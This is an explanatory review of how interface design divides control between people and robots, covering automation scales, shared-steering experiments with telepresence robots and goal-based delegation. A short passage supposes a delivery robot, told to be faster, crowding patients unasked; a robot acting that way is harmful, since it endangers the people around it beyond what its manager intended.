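# Keeping or handing over control: how interaction design affects what people delegate to telepresence robots, collaborative robots and autonomous vehicles

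## What it means to leave a decision to a robot

Delegating to a robot means leaving a decision to the machine while a person keeps control of the goal or can take the decision back. A commuter delegates when she lets her car hold its lane, as does an office worker at home who logs into a wheeled video screen and sends it to a meeting room, or a nurse who lets a delivery cart find its own way down the ward. Engineers have studied this kind of delegation since at least the 1970s. What people delegate depends partly on the interface, meaning the controls, displays and signals through which they deal with the machine. Designers make these choices early, and if they leave the steering wheel out of a car, a passenger has little means of steering it.

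In the 2014 Brookings report *How humans respond to robots*, social roboticist Heather Knight proposed sorting these partnerships into three kinds. Telepresence robots let a person see and act in a distant place. Collaborative robots work among people in hospitals, shops or homes. Autonomous vehicles carry people inside them. Knight concluded that good design, and regulation that encourages and protects it, will influence whether users want to keep humans in control (as with telepresence robots), collaborate with a robot in a shared space, or leave decisions to the vehicle they are riding in.

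Knight did not test this framework, and some of her own examples do not fit the pairing. Mars rovers are telepresence machines, but their safeguards stop them from completing a command that would take them over a cliff, because their operators are too far away to react in time. Airline pilots sit inside their vehicle but still handle takeoff and landing. The three categories mostly describe where the person is, not how much control the person hands over, which Knight placed on a sliding scale. She would give more control to the robot when it must react fast, has better information about its surroundings than the operator does, or loses its radio link, and more to the person when the task needs human expertise, the robot is in view, or liability is at stake.

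How people feel about a robot can depend as much on who controls it as on what it does. Knight describes an exploratory study at Georgia Tech in which older people strongly disliked the idea that their children might visit them by robot, but liked the idea of a robot in their children's home that they could log into whenever they wanted, though the technology was much the same. Control was not the only difference, however, since the first robot would have replaced a visit in person and the second would have added a visit.

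### Goal, manoeuvre and motion

An employee at home with a cold uses an office robot to attend a meeting, and the robot has to cross a busy lobby. Someone or something must decide which meeting to attend, and whether to go at all. Manoeuvres must also be chosen, such as passing behind the queue at the reception desk or waiting for a gap. Finally, the speed and direction of the wheels must be controlled from moment to moment, with a sharp stop when a suitcase rolls into the way. Traffic engineers call these three layers strategic, tactical and operational.

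The employee can delegate at any of these layers. She might steer with the joystick and leave only the emergency stop to the robot, or click on a spot across the lobby and leave both the manoeuvre and the motion to it. Knight's scale suggests leaving quick reactions to the robot and goals to the employee, because an operator watching delayed video may not stop for a suitcase in time, while the robot has no information about how much the meeting matters. But the layers overlap. When a robot in a crowd slows down for a passer-by, it in effect lets that person go first, so a braking rule written for safety also affects how courteous the robot is.

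### From supervisory control to a ten-level scale

Engineers use the term supervisory control when a person sets the goals, watches the machine and steps in when needed. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, defines it as the human work of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Much of the early thinking came from research on undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how people control remote vehicles, with their manipulators and sensors, in search and recovery work. An operator on the surface may see little through murky water, so it helps to give the computer a short routine, such as unscrewing a nut, and to take control of the arm only if something goes wrong.

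Sheridan and Verplank also gave the field a ten-level scale of automation. What follows is the form that later writers usually reprint, applied to the choice of a way through the lobby:

1. The computer offers no help. The operator picks the way and drives it.
2. The computer shows every possible way.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It drives the recommended way if the operator approves.
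6. It drives that way unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time.
7. It drives, then always informs the operator.
8. It drives, and informs the operator if asked.
9. It drives, and informs the operator only if its own program so determines.
10. It picks the way and drives without regard to the operator.

The step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the biggest for the user, because at level 6 the robot goes ahead when the operator looks away, instead of staying still. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator learns afterwards, so the scale combines authority and information in a single ranking.

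Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four functions that a designer can automate, each to its own degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. The lobby robot might detect people and predict their paths without help, let the employee choose the gap, and then drive through it by itself. Automation would then be high for three functions and low for the one she may care about most. Parasuraman and his co-authors argued that automation changes what people do and does not merely reduce their work. They therefore wanted designers to judge a design first by its effects on the person: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Designers would then consider reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

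### The driving levels

Road vehicles have a separate scale, set out in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE, an engineering association, wrote this current edition with the standards body ISO, and a joint successor with the same title has been in preparation since August 2023. The six levels concern what SAE calls the dynamic driving task, meaning all the manoeuvre and motion decisions that driving in traffic requires in real time. The task does not include choosing the destination or departure time.

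| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Failure, or the limit of the system's conditions | If the person asks for control back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver already has it |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | System disengages at once |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | System disengages at once |
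| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A person who must be ready to take over | System disengages at once |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System | System may delay |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System, wherever a human driver could manage | System may delay |

From Level 3 upwards, the system is responsible for watching the road instead of the driver. At Level 3 the driver must still respond to a takeover request, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after issuing one. From Level 4 upwards the people on board are passengers, and the manufacturer may design the vehicle to stop them taking over in an emergency if that lowers the risk of a crash.

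The level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, not to the car. A driver whose car has adaptive cruise control and a Level 3 traffic-jam feature can pass through Levels 0, 1 and 3 on one trip to work. An observer cannot work out the level by watching the car, because it depends on the manufacturer's design and the instructions to the user. SAE International uses "role" to mean the role the design assigns, so a driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on still has the role of driver but is failing to perform it.

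### Why one number is not enough

The SAE levels describe how much of the driving is automated and do not cover the goal layer, which includes the choice of where to go. A courier's old van is at Level 0 even if dispatch software picks every stop and the order of the stops. A passenger in a Level 5 car who names any address she likes has given up all the driving but decides more about where to go than the courier does. SAE also leaves automatic emergency braking out of the levels because it acts only for a moment, so a Level 0 car may still brake when its driver has not.

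A single number also doesn't show change over time. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) reviews 42 papers on robots whose level of autonomy shifts while they work. One of its examples is a rescue robot that an operator steers while the radio link holds, and which must carry on by itself when the link drops. Its average level of autonomy would describe neither state. One also needs to know who starts the change, when and why. Sheridan and Verplank had already distinguished shared control, in which person and computer act at the same time, from traded control, in which only one of them acts at any moment (control switching).

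A deeper criticism, which Reinmund and colleagues trace through several authors, is that the scales treat control as a fixed quantity, so that whatever the machine gains the person loses. Jeffrey Bradshaw and co-authors argued that more autonomy need not reduce the need for human control, and that it tends to create new and demanding work for the operator. Ben Shneiderman proposed replacing the single axis with two, so that a design can be high on both automation and human control. For example, if the office robot balances, brakes and avoids feet by itself, the employee may well have more control over where it goes and whom it faces than she would with only a joystick and a laggy video feed.

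Shneiderman's axes are still a summary. To say who decides what, one has to ask of each decision who may make it, who makes it if nobody acts, and who can undo it and how fast.

### Authority, exercised control and felt control

Even such an inventory covers only formal authority, meaning what the design and the rules entitle a person to do. It leaves out exercised control, which is what she does with that authority, and how much in control she feels. The employee at home may have a stop button throughout, never press it, and still feel that she crossed the lobby herself. Another operator may push a joystick the whole way and feel like a bystander because the robot keeps altering his commands. Formal authority can also be of little use, as when a driver has every right to take the wheel but has not looked at the road for a minute.

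Felt control is called the sense of agency, which is the feeling of causing an action and its results. Takayama (2011), in *Perspectives on agency*, argued that people can perceive agency differently in the moment than they do on reflection. An expert surgeon may experience a teleoperated surgical robot as part of himself while using it, but on reflection he regards it as another machine in the hospital. The opposite happens with a foot that has gone to sleep, which feels like an object attached to the leg although its owner knows it is hers. These examples are illustrations, not measurements. The distinction still matters for experiments, because a questionnaire given after the task mostly records the reflective view, and people often have little insight into how they responded at the time.

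### How studies measure control, and why the measures disagree

Researchers determine formal authority from the system's design. To assess exercised control, they look at reliance, meaning whether people use the automation, override it or switch it off. They usually log overrides and the time people spend in each mode. Reliance is distinct from trust, which people report. It is also easy to misread. Suppose a robot makes 100 route choices, 10 of them bad. One operator overrides all 10 bad choices. Another replaces 10 good choices with worse ones and ends up with 20 bad routes, yet both operators have the same override count. A low count is also ambiguous, since it may result from justified confidence, inattention or an override button that people could not find.

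Task time and errors (collisions, wrong turns, missed targets) measure how well person and robot do together. They do not tell an experimenter who deserves the credit. For the cost to the person, a standard instrument is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland introduced in 1988. After a task, participants rate six things, usually on a scale from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version they then go through all 15 pairs of these and pick, in each pair, the one that contributed more to their workload. The number of times a participant picks an item is its weight *w*, and with *r* for the rating the score is

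workload = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15.

Many experimenters skip the paired comparisons and take a plain average. Either way, the score combines different complaints. A robot that does all the steering but moves slowly may reduce effort and increase frustration, so the total could barely change.

Researchers measure felt control by asking participants how far they agree with statements such as "I was in control of the robot's movement". They measure preference by asking people which version they would choose, or by letting them choose. Both measures depend on much besides the robot, so they can mislead a designer who uses them alone to compare robots. The Brookings report describes a comparison of hospital delivery robots on a surgery ward and a maternity ward. The robots worked the same way on both, but surgical staff grew frustrated when a robot got even slightly in the way,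 while maternity staff rated the robots as very effective and likeable.

The measures can disagree even when all of them are accurate. Someone who steers by hand may report more control and like it better while hitting more chairs. The disagreement that matters most for safety is harder to see in a short experiment. Mica Endsley, whom Reinmund and colleagues quote, describes an automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when they must. In a trial where nothing goes wrong, an overseer who has lost that awareness would record few overrides, good completion times and a low workload score, but a well-designed system would produce the same results. Distinguishing the two cases requires a trial in which the automation fails. The setting also matters. Most of the studies that Reinmund and colleagues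 reviewed took place in simulations or contrived physical environments, and they provided almost no qualitative evidence on what people experienced as a robot's autonomy changed.

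## How steering is divided between a remote operator and a robot

With direct steering, the employee with a cold drives the office robot across the lobby herself, and no software checks her commands before they reach the motors. This is harder than it looks because the camera shows her only part of the lobby, she may misjudge distances, and her commands arrive late. With a one-second delay, a robot rolling at one metre per second covers another metre after she lets go of the joystick. If her connection drops, a robot without a timeout may keep executing the last command it received. Macharet and Florencio (2012), in *A Collaborative Control System for Telepresence Robots*, programmed theirs to stop after 600 milliseconds without a new command.

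A robot's sensors and planning software can share the steering with a remote operator in several ways. The software can correct a dangerous command, take turns with the operator, or average her command with its own. It can also do all the driving while she adjusts the path it follows. The choice matters mainly when her commands conflict with the software's plan, for example when she steers to the left of a reception queue and the planned path goes to the right.

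### Safeguards against collisions

A safeguard changes the operator's command only when the sensors detect an obstacle. The mildest kind changes only the speed. *How Automatic Speed Control Based on Distance Affects User Behaviours* (Batmaz, Maiero and colleagues, 2020) describes software placed between the operator's controls and a Beam+, a commercial telepresence robot. With more than 120 centimetres free on all sides that the sensors covered, the robot drove as fast as the operator asked, up to a leisurely walking pace of 0.85 metres per second. As it approached an obstacle ahead, the software steadily lowered the speed to a minimum of 0.17 metres per second, the slowest at which the motors ran smoothly. The software did not stop the robot, so the operator could still drive slowly into a wall.

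Twelve people who had never driven a telepresence robot steered one through narrow passages, twice with the speed control and twice without. The speed control cut collisions by about 42 per cent, from roughly 25 per run to 15. The published averages, 6.36 without it and 3.69 with it, are lower because they count four kinds of contact separately (touches and harder hits, front and back). Front hits hard enough to shift an object fell from 5.6 to 1.0 per run. Rear hits also halved, although the software used no rear sensors, perhaps because people drove more carefully. In one narrowing tunnel, the slowdown seemed to serve as a warning, and participants corrected their steering. Runs averaged 357 seconds with the speed control and 342 without. Batmaz and colleagues found this difference was not significant (p = 0.067), but twelve people are too few to rule out a real one. The experimenters taped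 over gaps at sensor height, which made the obstacles easier to detect than they would be in a real lobby.

A speed limit cannot steer around anything. Takayama, Marder-Eppstein and colleagues (2011), in *Assisted Driving of a Mobile Remote Presence System*, built a safeguard that can. They worked at the robotics company Willow Garage, where they had noticed that many remote operators felt embarrassed in front of colleagues when their robot bumped into things. The operator of their robot dragged a ball on a web page in the direction she wanted to go. The software then did the following:

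1. It built a costmap, a grid that assigns a cost to each small patch of floor. A laser scanner on the base supplied the obstacles, and the software raised the cost of the floor within 55 centimetres of them.
2. It simulated where the operator's command would take the robot.
3. If that path was clear, it passed the command to the motors unchanged.
4. If not, it searched among similar commands, whose turning component differed from hers by no more than 20 degrees, and sent the safe one nearest to her own.
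5. If it found no safe command in that window, the robot stood still.

The width of the window determines how much steering the operator delegates. A narrow window lets her drive close enough to a person to hold a conversation, but the software may then be unable to help her through a tight doorway. The 20-degree window was a compromise between these two needs. An arrow over the video showed the robot's actual direction, and the operator could turn the assistance off with a checkbox.

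To test the safeguard, Takayama and her co-authors recruited 24 adults, none of them roboticists, who logged in from their homes or offices. Each drove one assisted and one unassisted lap of a room full of tables, chairs and whiteboards, and half had the assistance first. They hit an average of 1.08 obstacles with assistance and 3.46 without it, but the assisted lap took 199 seconds instead of 135. Some of the extra time came from stalls, when the robot was stuck for 30 seconds and an experimenter then moved it by hand. Even with 30 seconds subtracted for each stall, the assisted laps took 38 seconds longer. The assistance did not significantly change any of the workload ratings. Takayama and her co-authors therefore recommended it as an option for places where accuracy matters more than speed, such as a crowded room.

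The operators' times also varied with their individual traits. People with an internal locus of control believe they control events, while people with an external one believe they have less control. The more internal half of the group took 210 seconds on average, and the more external half took 131. Operators who did well on a test of mentally rotating shapes were also faster, at 148 seconds compared with 190 for the others. Once the analysis included these traits and gaming experience, the assistance no longer had a significant effect on either time or collisions.

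The published analysis pools the assisted and unassisted laps and reports no test of whether the internal group lost more time when the assistance was on, so it does not show that people who like to be in charge fought the robot. The error term has 41 degrees of freedom, a number that reflects how many independent observations the test relies on, yet only 24 people took part. A person's locus of control is the same on both laps, so with three traits in the model, no more than 20 degrees of freedom should remain for judging them. The figure of 41 suggests that the analysis treated the two laps as if different people had driven them, which makes differences between people look more certain than they are. The traits also seem unlikely to explain away the effect of the assistance, since everyone drove both with and without it and had the same traits each time. The simple comparison of each person's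 two laps is probably a better guide to that effect. The researchers had not predicted the result for locus of control, so it should be tested again.

A safeguard need not make people slower. Earlier work by Crandall and Goodrich, which Takayama and colleagues cite, found operators about 35 per cent more efficient with shared control than with direct control. Macharet and Florencio also got a gain in speed, by treating the operator's key presses as general guidance towards a direction. In their potential-field method, the keys pull the robot one way, nearby obstacles push it away, and it moves along the sum of the two. With ρ for the distance to an obstacle, ρ₀ for the distance at which the push begins and *k* for a scaling factor, the repulsive potential is

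*U* = (*k*/2) · (1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)².

If ρ₀ is one metre, the potential is nine times as high at 25 centimetres as at 50, so the push grows quickly as the robot nears an obstacle. Eighteen people drove an office-like course with and without this help. With it, most hit nothing, and they finished sooner. This differs from the Willow Garage result, perhaps because the push slides the robot past an obstacle where a failed search would halt it, or because a depth camera detected things above and below the laser's plane. After a collision, the experimenter cleared the obstacle away if necessary. This mostly saved time on the laps with more collisions, so the measured speed advantage may be too small. The two studies used different robots and courses, and neither settles which method is faster.

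### Taking turns

Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing but Not Caring*, used a typical version of control switching as their baseline. The robot drives itself towards a goal until the operator presses a button, and from then on it follows her joystick:

*u* = *u*_human while she gives input, and *u* = *u*_robot otherwise.

Here *u* is the command to the motors, consisting of a forward speed and a rate of turning. Other designs switch control when a preset condition is met, instead of when the operator presses a button. The button design is easy to explain, and the robot follows the operator's command in full while she holds the button. But she gets no help with the steering while she does so, and must cope with the delay herself. She also has to manage the changeovers, because when she lets go, the software returns to its own plan, which may lead straight back to whatever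 she was avoiding.

### Blending two commands

Blending mixes the two commands continuously. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, gave the rule that later work usually starts from, and they developed it further in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013):

*u* = (1 − α) · *u*_human + α · *u*_robot.

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and the rule that sets it is called the arbitration. The operator steers alone at α = 0, and the robot is fully autonomous at α = 1. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) points out that control switching is the special case in which α is always either 0 or 1. According to Dragan and Srinivasa, potential fields also fit the formula, since they blend the operator's command with a command to move away from obstacles. Cars in which the driver and the system turn the same wheel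 raise a similar question of how to weight the two inputs.

Suppose the employee steers 30° to the left to get round the queue, while the software's plan goes 10° to the right. Counting left as positive, a low weight gives

0.75 × 30° + 0.25 × (−10°) = 20°,

a weaker turn to the left. With α = 0.75 the result is

0.25 × 30° + 0.75 × (−10°) = 0°.

The robot goes straight ahead into the queue in the lobby, although neither the operator's command nor the software's plan called for that. The two turns cancel whenever the software steers *k* times as far to the opposite side and α equals 1/(1 + *k*). In the example, *k* is one third. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that blending can't keep a robot at a standstill permanently unless the software opposes every command the operator tries in exactly this proportion. Otherwise, she can always get it moving with a different command. The proof covers only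 standstills, so blending two good routes can still produce a bad one.

*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) generalizes this objection. When there is more than one sensible way past an obstacle, a linear blend is suboptimal because it combines one path from the operator with one from the robot, and the two can conflict. If the operator's path is unsafe, the designer has to add a separate rule that gives nearly all the weight to the robot. The paper proposes keeping several candidate paths for the robot and treating the operator's command as a sign of which paths she would probably accept. The software then looks for a path that is both safe and close to her choice. In the lobby, it would probably take the robot round the left side of the queue, giving people a little more room than she had.

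Before any blending, the software needs a command of its own, so it must predict where the operator is heading. The crudest way is to assume the nearest goal. Dragan and Srinivasa compared this with a method that takes account of the movement so far. For each possible goal, the software adds the route already covered to the shortest route that remains, and subtracts the shortest route from the start. What is left is the detour the operator would have made if that were her goal, and a longer detour makes the goal less likely. In the simplest form,

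P(goal) ∝ e^(−detour).

Suppose the robot has rolled four metres. The reception desk is now 5 metres away and was 6 metres from the start, so going there by this route would be a detour of 3 metres. The lift is 6.2 metres away and was 10 metres from the start, so the detour would be only 0.2 metres. If both goals were equally likely at the start, the formula gives the lift a probability of about 94 per cent, although the desk is nearer. In recordings of people steering a robot arm, this method identified the correct object for much more of the movement than the nearest-goal method did. The formula does badly when two goals lie in line. Dragan and Srinivasa note that people make similar mistakes in a crowded room, where others on the way often intercept someone walking towards a friend at the back.

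Dragan and Srinivasa made α, the weight given to the robot's prediction, depend on confidence, *c* = max(0, 1 − *d*/*D*), where *d* is the distance to the predicted goal and *D* is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. They tested two arbitration rules. With timid assistance, α rose with confidence but levelled off before the robot took full control. With aggressive assistance, the robot took over as soon as confidence passed a threshold.

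Eight students tried both ways of dividing the steering. A sensor tracked their arm movements and a robot arm followed. The task was always to grasp the farther of two objects on a table. In half the tasks, the researchers told the software which object was the target. In the other half, the software assumed it was the nearer one until the student had moved clearly towards the other. The objects were either within easy reach or at the limit of what the interface could manage. A task took about 28 seconds on average. A wrong prediction added 30 seconds, and having the objects at the limit added 23.

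Aggressive assistance was 19 seconds slower overall, but only because the experiment was designed to make the software wrong so often. On hard tasks with a correct prediction, it was faster for every participant. On easy tasks with a correct prediction, the two kinds of assistance were about equally fast, and with a wrong prediction, timid assistance was clearly better. From this, Dragan and Srinivasa calculated that aggressive assistance saves time on the whole if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16 per cent of cases. The study involved only eight students, two objects and one arm, so this figure can hardly be used as a threshold for robots in lobbies, but it does show that aggressive assistance stops saving time after relatively few mistakes.

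Participants mostly preferred whichever mode was faster. All eight favoured aggressive help on hard tasks when the robot's prediction was right. On easy tasks opinions were split, and some preferred timid help, although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. A few followed the robot's movement in the aggressive mode without noticing that they were no longer steering. When the robot set off for the wrong object, people quickly pushed the other way, which lowered the confidence measure and returned control of the arm to them. According to Dragan and Srinivasa's short report on the same study, *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, users who had seen the robot go wrong no longer trusted the aggressive mode and could not tell from its motion whether it was right. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that arbitration should depend on how reliable the robot's prediction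 is and how well the user can manage alone.

Better prediction has not removed the split in opinion. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) had the software choose actions that would help on average across all the goals the user might have, instead of settling on one. People finished sooner and with less input than under the usual method of predicting first and then blending, but their ratings were mixed, and they described a trade-off between keeping authority and finishing quickly. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a navigation study, tested software that gives little help in open space and more when the robot is about to hit something or reach the predicted goal. Most participants chose it over two alternatives. The study also recorded familiar complaints that the robot seemed to have "a mind of its own", sometimes did not follow commands, and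 approached the goal in ways people did not want.

### Changing the robot's planned path

All these methods act on the current steering command, so the operator's influence ends when she releases the controls. Kalliokoski and his co-authors had this problem with an earlier design, which let users push an autonomous robot off its course. The robot returned to its own plan as soon as they stopped pushing, and users described a feeling of "fighting against the robot". In the new version, the researchers let the operator influence the plan instead of the steering command.

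The operator sees the robot's intended path drawn over the video. When she holds a trigger, moves the joystick sideways and lets go, the software treats this as a request to move a corresponding distance to that side, up to five metres. It then adjusts the costmap, a grid that gives each patch of floor a cost to cross. Obstacles keep the highest cost, 255, and the cost falls with distance from them. The software creates a low-cost strip, or valley, around the line she requested and raises the cost of the floor outside it. Then it looks for the lowest-cost path to the goal. If each cell costs 1 to cross, plus 50 if it lies outside the valley, a direct route of 20 cells outside the valley costs 1,020. A detour of 24 cells, 18 of them inside the valley, costs 324, so the robot takes the detour. If a sofa blocks the middle of the valley, the robot goes round it, preferably on the side she steered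 towards.

The robot does all the driving, and the operator limits its speed with a lever. Her correction lasts for the length of the valley, so she does not have to keep pushing the lever. Remote assistants do something similar when they propose a path to a driverless car.

Kalliokoski and colleagues compared this method with control switching in two experiments, each with a different group of 20 people. Participants wore virtual-reality headsets and guided a simulated robot through a forest full of toxic pools, which its software could not detect. Their controls had a one-second delay. In the second experiment, participants also had to report the animals they saw, because the point of delegating the driving is to free attention for something else. The researchers expected path changing to lower the workload.

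| | Experiment 1, path changing | Experiment 1, switching | Experiment 2, path changing | Experiment 2, switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 48.5 | 50.9 | 50.6 | 50.3 |
| Completion time (seconds) | 283 | 287 | 324 | 335 |
| Felt control (mean rating) | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.45 | 5.65 |
| People who preferred it | 9 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

None of these differences was significant, and neither was the difference in exposure to the toxic pools. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference and no difference, and concluded that the methods perform alike. For workload in the first experiment, the data were about five times as probable if there was no difference as if there was one. With 20 people, that conclusion may be too confident. The reported means and test statistic imply a 95 per cent confidence interval for the workload difference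 from about 10 points lower with path changing to 5 points higher, and a 10-point reduction would be worthwhile. The samples also exclude 12 recruits who could not finish both tasks without taking off the headset. The robot could not detect the pools, so people had to correct it repeatedly under either method. The results might differ where the planned path is usually good.

Participants were evenly split in preference but held definite opinions. Those who chose switching said it was simpler and gave them more control, and some felt less motion sickness. Those who chose path changing found it less effort and easier to use with the delay. The second experiment also measured locus of control, which did not differ between the two groups (average scores of 29.4 and 30.8). This does not support the idea that an internal locus of control makes people reject a robot's help.

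### A robot that stands for its operator

The operator of a rescue robot can concentrate on driving, but in telepresence, as Macharet and Florencio point out, the main task is often a conversation, and driving only serves it. That is a good reason to automate the driving. However, people near the robot treat it as the person on its screen. If the software turns the robot away from a receptionist mid-conversation to make room for a passer-by, she may well conclude that the employee has lost interest, though she would probably think nothing of a delivery cart doing the same.

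*Examining the implications of automation on user autonomy in robot-mediated presence* (Boudouraki, 2024) is a position paper based on earlier research, with no experiment of its own. Its central term is accountability, which means that others can expect an action or explain it from the situation. For example, someone who turns to look at you may be about to speak, so you can get ready to answer. Telepresence users already have trouble with this because the people around the robot do not know how much the user can see or hear, and tend either to neglect her or to help too much. Automation could help by keeping the robot's camera on whoever is talking, or by stopping the robot at a polite distance. It could also make the problem worse if the camera stays on the speaker while the user is trying to draw attention to something across the room, because the others could not make sense of her behaviour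 or tell which movements she chose.

Boudouraki also points out that someone has to decide what counts as polite. Comfortable distance and eye contact vary between cultures and individuals, and a robot that standardises them gives all its users the same manners. One telepresence robot for guards in Japanese shopping malls rewords what its operators say into more polite stock phrases. Disabled users may depend on telepresence robots more than others do, and so have less choice about accepting this standardisation. In Boudouraki's view, automation can reduce a user's autonomy but can also support it when the robot's actions reflect what the user intends.

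Her argument applies to each way of dividing the steering. A 20-degree swerve around a chair may look like a snub to the person standing beside it. With blending, the operator may not know whether she or the robot caused a turn. Operators who steer directly also make movements they did not choose, such as bumping into a colleague, and collisions of this kind caused the embarrassment at Willow Garage. The steering experiments offer little help in weighing these risks, because they mostly measured how the operator fared and not what bystanders thought of the robot.

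In experiments with a humanoid telepresence robot, people who watched it take part in a small meeting responded well to movements it made by itself, as long as there were not too many. This was true of both reflex-like movements, such as blinking, and movements that normally express an intention, such as nodding or looking at someone's face. The results for remote users suggested that movements of the second kind should be automated more carefully. This fits Boudouraki's concern, since a nod, unlike a blink, commits the user to something.

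Batmaz and colleagues moved their tests of speed control from the obstacle course to a conference-like setting, where participants had to navigate a dense space and also talk to people. Automatic slowing still reduced collisions and driving time slightly. About half of the participants preferred having it because it made driving smoother and safer, while others did not want an automatic mechanism to influence them, even though it never changed the direction of travel. Batmaz and colleagues advised designers to let users decide when to switch it on.

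## Giving goals instead of steering commands

The employee with a cold can also tell the office robot where she wants to be instead of steering it. The less detail her command contains, the more she delegates. A push on the joystick controls the robot for a fraction of a second, so the software has little to decide. If she names a meeting room, the software has to work out every movement for the next several minutes.

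| Command | Example in the lobby | What the software decides | When she has to act again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | Half a metre per second, slightly left | At most, whether to slow down or swerve | All the time |
| Waypoint | Go to this spot by the lift | The path and speed to that spot | When the robot arrives |
| Named manoeuvre | Pass behind the queue | Path, speed, timing, and where the queue ends | When the manoeuvre ends or fails |
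| Goal with constraints | Be in room 4 by ten and keep out of the café | Which manoeuvres to make, and in what order | When the robot cannot meet the goal |

A larger command saves effort only if the software interprets it as the operator intended. She needs an accurate map to send the robot to a spot on it, while sending the robot behind a queue requires software that can tell a queue from three people chatting and find the back of it.

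Christopher Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, a paper on military drones, took delegation between people as his model. He distinguished five ways for a supervisor to instruct a subordinate:

- With a goal, she names a state of the world, and the subordinate may use any available means to bring it about.
- With a plan, she names a series of actions, and the subordinate carries them out whatever the result.
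- With a constraint, she names something to avoid.
- With a stipulation, she names something that the solution must include.
- With a policy, she says how much she values different outcomes, and the subordinate weighs them.

The difference between a goal and a plan matters when circumstances change. Suppose someone moves the employee's meeting from room 4 to room 6. If she gave the robot the goal of attending the meeting, it should go to room 6, whereas if she only told it to take the lift and enter room 4, it will end up in an empty room.

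A policy is a set of statements, each with a value, and the software scores each option by adding up the values of the statements that would be true of it. The employee might assign −10 to arriving late, −3 to passing within half a metre of someone, and −1 to going through the café. A direct route that squeezes past a visitor then scores −3, a slow detour that makes her late scores −10, and a punctual route through the café scores −1, so the robot goes through the café, even though she never mentioned any of these routes. Miller suggests policies for cases where a supervisor must give instructions well before knowing what will happen, and his team built one for sharing out communications bandwidth on a battlefield.

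### Calling a play

Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), proposed "delegation interfaces" modelled on a sports team's playbook. Players already know the outline of each play, so when the coach calls one, he or she needs to add only what is special about the occasion. The software equivalent is a task model, shared by person and machine, that breaks each named task into smaller ones, down to actions the machine can carry out by itself.

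Miller describes one such play in detail, from a prototype for planning missions by uncrewed combat aircraft. The play is called "Airfield Denial", and a mission leader uses it as follows:

1. She selects Airfield Denial from a menu of three missions.
2. The software loads the outline. The aircraft fly in, attack and fly out, and they may also suppress air defences before or during the attack.
3. She supplies four things that the software can't guess, namely the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. She does this by pointing at a map.
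4. She picks the aircraft, or leaves the choice to the planning software.
5. If she wants to, she opens up any phase and adds detail. For the flight in, she can choose between flying in formation and flying dispersed, limit the altitude on take-off, and set the points to fly through.
6. She presses "Finish Plan". The planning software fills in whatever she left open, or reports that no plan will work, for example because the target is too far away for the fuel on board.

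A leader in a hurry can produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections. Another leader might specify each turn of the inbound flight and leave the return flight to the software. Since no single level of automation fits such a plan, Miller and Parasuraman redefined a level as a pattern of roles and authorisations set for each task.

The prototype accepted plans and stipulations, but a leader could not yet give it a bare goal ("destroy this airfield") or a prohibition ("do not fly through this valley"). It also planned missions before take-off. To call the same play for an aircraft already in the air, the software would have to detect that the take-off step no longer applies, which Miller listed as an open problem.

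### Instructions in ordinary language

Miller wanted supervisor and machine to share a language that is easy to use. A menu of plays gives them only a small shared vocabulary. With a language model, the employee could type "go over to Anna", but the difficulty would then be working out what she meant, for example if there were two Annas in the lobby.

A designer can handle ambiguous instructions by having the model list several readings and give each a probability. Say it gives 0.60 to the Anna at reception, 0.35 to the Anna by the lift and 0.05 to a café called Anna's. If the robot ignores readings below 0.20, two remain, and it should ask which Anna the employee means. With the cut-off at 0.40, it would go straight to reception. A higher cut-off therefore leads to fewer interruptions but more mistakes, and the right setting depends on how bad a mistake would be. Going up to the wrong colleague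 is awkward, whereas throwing away the wrong box of documents can't be undone. When the robot asks, it also has to say where this Anna is standing, because the employee would answer yes to "Shall I go to Anna?" whichever Anna the software had picked.

A goal can also be vague because the person giving it prefers it that way. Nils Köbis and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that people cheated more when they delegated a task by setting a goal than when they had to write explicit rules. Participants delegated the reporting of die rolls, which determined their pay, to software. To cheat by writing rules, they had to spell out the false report, but when setting a goal they could ask for more profit and leave the false reporting to the program. It is unclear whether this carries over to physical robots, but it could. For example, a delivery robot told to be faster may crowd patients in the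 corridor, even though its manager never asked for that.

### Who adjusts the automation

With plays, the person decides how much to delegate each time. Researchers call this adaptable automation, but the operator may have to make the decision when she is busiest. In adaptive automation, the system changes its own share of the work, typically taking on more when the operator seems overloaded. It can do this without her asking, which makes mode confusion (a false belief about which functions the machine is currently performing) more likely.

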